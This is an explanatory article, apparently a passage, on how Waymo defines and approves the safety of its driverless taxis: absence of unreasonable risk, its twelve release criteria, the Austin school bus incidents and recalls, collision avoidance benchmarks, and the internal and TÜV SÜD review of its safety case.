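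On this evidence, Waymo has a positive risk balance for injuries on city streets compared with the average driver. The company does not conclude from this that its cars are safe enough. It says its safety case must establish AUR before release, and that the crash record serves as a check afterwards.

### The school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation later asked the company about 19 documented cases in Austin. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a software recall on 5 December but declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools. The company believed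 that recent software changes were sufficient.

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said the company had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but that its cars should still behave better around school buses (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). The first remark is about positive risk balance, and the second is closer to absence of unreasonable risk.

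The problem continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus while children were boarding. The car had stopped for the bus, which had its stop arms out, before any other vehicle did. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, records that five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

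In a crash comparison, this event adds nothing to Waymo's total. If the other five vehicles had human drivers, as seems likely, a comparison of behaviour might not have counted against Waymo either. But a child stepping out from behind the bus could have been killed, and the company could train its assistants and change its software. An engineer working towards AUR would have reason to address the hazard without first finding out how often human drivers in Austin do the same.

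On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The query is not a finding that the remaining risk is unreasonable, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

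Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on 30 November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers there.

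## Why does Waymo use absence of unreasonable risk as its safety goal?

Waymo gives two main reasons. The first is that industry standards and US law already define safety in terms of unreasonable risk, so any company that puts cars on American roads has to meet that test. The second is that a fleet can have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still behave badly in particular situations. Waymo does compare its cars with human drivers, but it treats the result as part of the evidence for absence of unreasonable risk.

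### Before and after the 2021 paper

Waymo's choice of AUR predates Favarò's paper. In October 2020 Webb and colleagues wrote that "one guiding principle" in approving new software or a new area is whether the change results in a condition of safety, which they defined as the absence of unreasonable risk. They also stated a company philosophy that begins with a promise to reduce traffic injuries and deaths, which is closer to PRB. So Waymo already had a comparative aim for its fleet and a different test for each release. By 2023 AUR had become the "top-level goal" of the safety case that Favarò and colleagues describe.

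Webb and colleagues also had practical doubts about comparisons with people. They considered an ordinary driving test too low a bar, because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic. A computer never drinks or texts, so a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers would favor the car before anyone had tested it. Webb and colleagues instead chose a "nominal safe driver" as their benchmark, and admitted that it is hard to find human data that match a particular system's driving conditions.

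Waymo later moved away from the phrase "positive risk balance" as well. In 2023 Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported on the company's first million miles with nobody at the wheel in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. In a footnote, they cite Favarò's 2021 paper, describe the meaning of PRB as "still being shaped externally" and prefer "positive safety impact". Waymo has kept this vocabulary in *Safe to Deploy*, a plain-language summary of its approach, where "Safety Impact" refers to the analysis of performance after deployment. This covers only the outcome sense of PRB, not the development sense, so it avoids the ambiguity Favarò had pointed out.

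Two other Waymo papers draw on her argument. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) cites her on the disagreement over how much an aggregate comparison is worth and whether it is sufficient. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favarò, Victor and colleagues, 2023) cites her for the statement that a comparison with human crash rates "can support" a finding of adequate safety. Neither paper credits her with Waymo's choice of goal.

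### Breaking the goal into hazards

"Unreasonable risk" is too broad to test directly, so Favarò and colleagues divide it into three kinds of hazard:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of its sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, for instance too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet in a complicated world, and include a malicious stranger getting into a car.

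The categories and their remedies overlap. For example, the company could deal with a dirty camera by fitting a cleaning system, programming the car to slow down, or having depot staff check the lens.

A hazard causes harm through a chain of events, and Waymo can set a criterion at any point in that chain. Suppose a parked van hides a crosswalk, the taxi fails to slow down, a pedestrian steps out, and neither can avoid the collision. A limit on injuries would apply only after the collision, whereas a limit on speed past parked vans would apply every time the taxi passed one, before anyone was hurt. Engineers call injury counts lagging indicators and measures such as speed leading indicators. A goal of AUR lets Waymo treat a risk as unreasonable based on leading indicators alone.

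This method depends on Waymo identifying a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires a usable indicator for each kind of hazard and a way for the company to tell when its criteria cover enough. The first requirement seems the hardest to meet, since nobody can set a criterion for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

For behavioural hazards, the 2023 paper lists five dimensions that a set of acceptance criteria should cover. The examples here apply them to the taxi.

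| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Minor harm from serious harm, partly on a medical scale from 1 to 6 | A bump at walking pace, or an impact at 25 mph |
| Conflict role | Starting a conflict from responding to one | The taxi cuts off a cyclist, or a pedestrian steps in front of the taxi |
| Behavioural capability | Obeying traffic rules, staying out of conflicts, and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun | Yielding at the crosswalk, slowing beside the van, or braking hard |
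| Functionality status | Normal operation from degraded operation | All sensors work, or one has failed |
| Level of aggregation | Rates over many miles from single events | Pedestrian injuries per million miles, or one close pass |

The level of aggregation matters most for the choice between PRB and AUR. An aggregate-level criterion applies to a rate, such as injuries per million miles, with a margin of statistical error, while an event-level criterion applies to what the car did in one situation. Favarò and colleagues want both, because an aggregate rate can miss a dangerous act that hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Reviewers looking at single events, in turn, might find each low-speed bump defensible and miss that the fleet has too many of them.

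Regulators also act on individual events. The Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) reports that, despite Waymo's low crash rate, California barred the company's driverless taxis from freeways after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò and her co-authors call the choice between the two levels a "false choice" and cite Koopman and Widen there. They also reject the idea that the choice reflects a dispute between utilitarians, who would minimise total harm, and deontologists, who would judge the act itself. Koopman and Widen would probably accept much of this, since they too want both a good overall record and acceptable conduct in each case. They disagree with Waymo more sharply about who should judge that conduct. They look to the courts and negligence law, while Waymo's release process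 relies on its own staff.

### The twelve criteria

The 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. The first three criteria in the table concern engineering, the next six concern driving, and the last three concern problems found in testing or service. SAE published a journal version in January 2026, with the subtitle changed from "Approval Guidelines" to the more tentative "Proposed Criteria".

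| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to emergencies that other road users cause |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
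| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing, and cars that staff must retrieve |
| Rules-of-the-road compliance | Performance against testable versions of traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road user interactions | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios with high injury potential, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
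| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New problems on the road, with the option of suspending service |

Several of these criteria cover the company's procedures as well as the car. Under risk management, for example, Waymo checks whether its teams resolve open safety issues on time. A crash comparison would not reveal a growing backlog of these issues until one of them caused a crash.

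### Collision avoidance and the attentive driver

Collision avoidance testing compares the car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Kusano and colleagues point out that no human driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away at times to adjust a control or reach for something. In simulations of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

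The model's response time *T* is a linear function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold, *R*:

*T* = *a* + *b* × *R*

*R* is shorter when a pedestrian steps out suddenly than when a car drifts gradually into the lane, and a shorter *R* gives a faster response. Waymo makes the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. If *a* fell by 0.2 seconds (an invented figure), a model car at 25 miles per hour would react about two metres sooner. Waymo also simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a person has to choose one.

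Waymo builds the scenarios from human crash records, studies of everyday driving and its own road tests. Many begin with sensor data from a test track, where engineers use mannequins when a scene would be too dangerous for people. The software then drives through the scenarios in simulation. Waymo avoids filling the set with scenarios that the NIEON model always passes or always fails, since those can't be used to distinguish a good driver from a mediocre one. To check the set, engineers vary the model's response time and add scenarios if its failure rate doesn't change by a statistically significant amount.

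In the 2022 version, the car had to match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious injury events within each group of similar scenarios, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. A collision with an adult pedestrian counted as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 10 percent. For a child, the threshold was 1.5 percent, partly because the injury model did not account for age.

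Grouping the results this way guards against risk transfer, because good performance around cars cannot make up for poor performance around pedestrians. Within a group, however, the taxi could still make up for doing worse than NIEON with one pedestrian by doing better with another. The test also leaves out sensor failures and later collisions, such as when a following car hits the taxi after it brakes. The pass mark is less definite in the 2025 paper, which mentions minimum scores that vary between groups but doesn't specify whether the taxi must still equal NIEON in every group.

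### Predicted crashes

To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates how often the new release will crash and compares the estimate with a human crash rate, adjusted to make the two comparable. This comparison is PRB in the development sense. A good result satisfies one of Waymo's twelve criteria, whereas it might be enough for approval if PRB were the whole goal.

The estimate combines crashes on the road with simulated ones. When a test driver takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't. The data Waymo released in 2020 covered over six million miles and included 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 were simulated. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the difference from the human rate, whether the new release does better than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of interaction.

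*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* describes a "credibility paradox" in comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo detects even very minor contacts, so it has plenty of data on them, but human drivers often don't report theirs. The paper cites an estimate that 24.3 percent of injury crashes and 59.7 percent of crashes that only damage property go unreported to police. Human records are good for serious crashes, but a safe fleet has too few of these crashes for a precise rate. Waymo's data are therefore weakest for the most serious crashes, which is a good reason to also test rare emergencies directly.

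### Traffic rules

To assess compliance with the rules of the road, Waymo first interprets them as specific requirements for the car. A duty to stop for a school bus, for instance, becomes requirements for how the car recognises the signals, where it stops and when it may move again. The software must reach minimum scores in groups of test scenarios. For the rules it considers most important, Waymo also compares the predicted rate of violations per mile, or of successes per encounter, with a target. Reviewers also examine a sample of individual events.

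Waymo compares its cars' compliance with traffic rules against its own targets rather than against human drivers, many of whom routinely break those rules. A target expressed as a rate may still allow some violations, and Waymo does not publish that rate. The school bus incidents in Austin also show that having a criterion for obeying the rules does not guarantee that the cars will obey them.

### Who approves a release

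Each method has an owner at Waymo who recommends targets and reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, approves both the targets and the release. It must approve the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

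The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the total expected harm. At a predicted rate of one serious injury per two million miles, a fleet limited to one million miles would cause half a serious injury on average. But the cap doesn't change each passenger's risk per mile, so it cannot by itself make an unreasonable risk to that passenger reasonable.

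No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and her co-authors write that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments. The board weighs the twelve results qualitatively because Waymo considers it impossible, for now, to combine risks as different as cyberattacks, hardware faults and driving errors into one figure. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means outsiders cannot reproduce the decision by calculation.

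Without published targets, outside scrutiny is even harder. The 2025 paper leaves minimum benchmarks for industry and regulators to agree on later, which they have not yet done. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that participants reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria or safety arguments. Favarò and her co-authors also caution that their criteria are not sufficient alone, because they depend on tools, staff and management processes that the 2025 paper does not describe.

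Waymo is also judging its own product, though it has some internal safeguards. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and they must record the limitations of each argument and the alternatives they rejected. Another reviewer then checks the case for bias. But all of these people work for Waymo. In 2021 the company proposed that US regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, which would leave this arrangement largely in place.

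### The outside audit

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification firm, had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. The auditors found that the programme followed a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo builds and maintains its safety case in an orderly way. In the announcement, Waymo does not mention any independent check of the targets or of the risk that remains on the road.

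TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's work with police and other emergency responders, as Waymo (2024) announced. In 2025 it also audited the remote assistance programme, including the training. It spent several days watching operations and found that the programme conformed to the consortium's guidance. The remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came about two months after that announcement.
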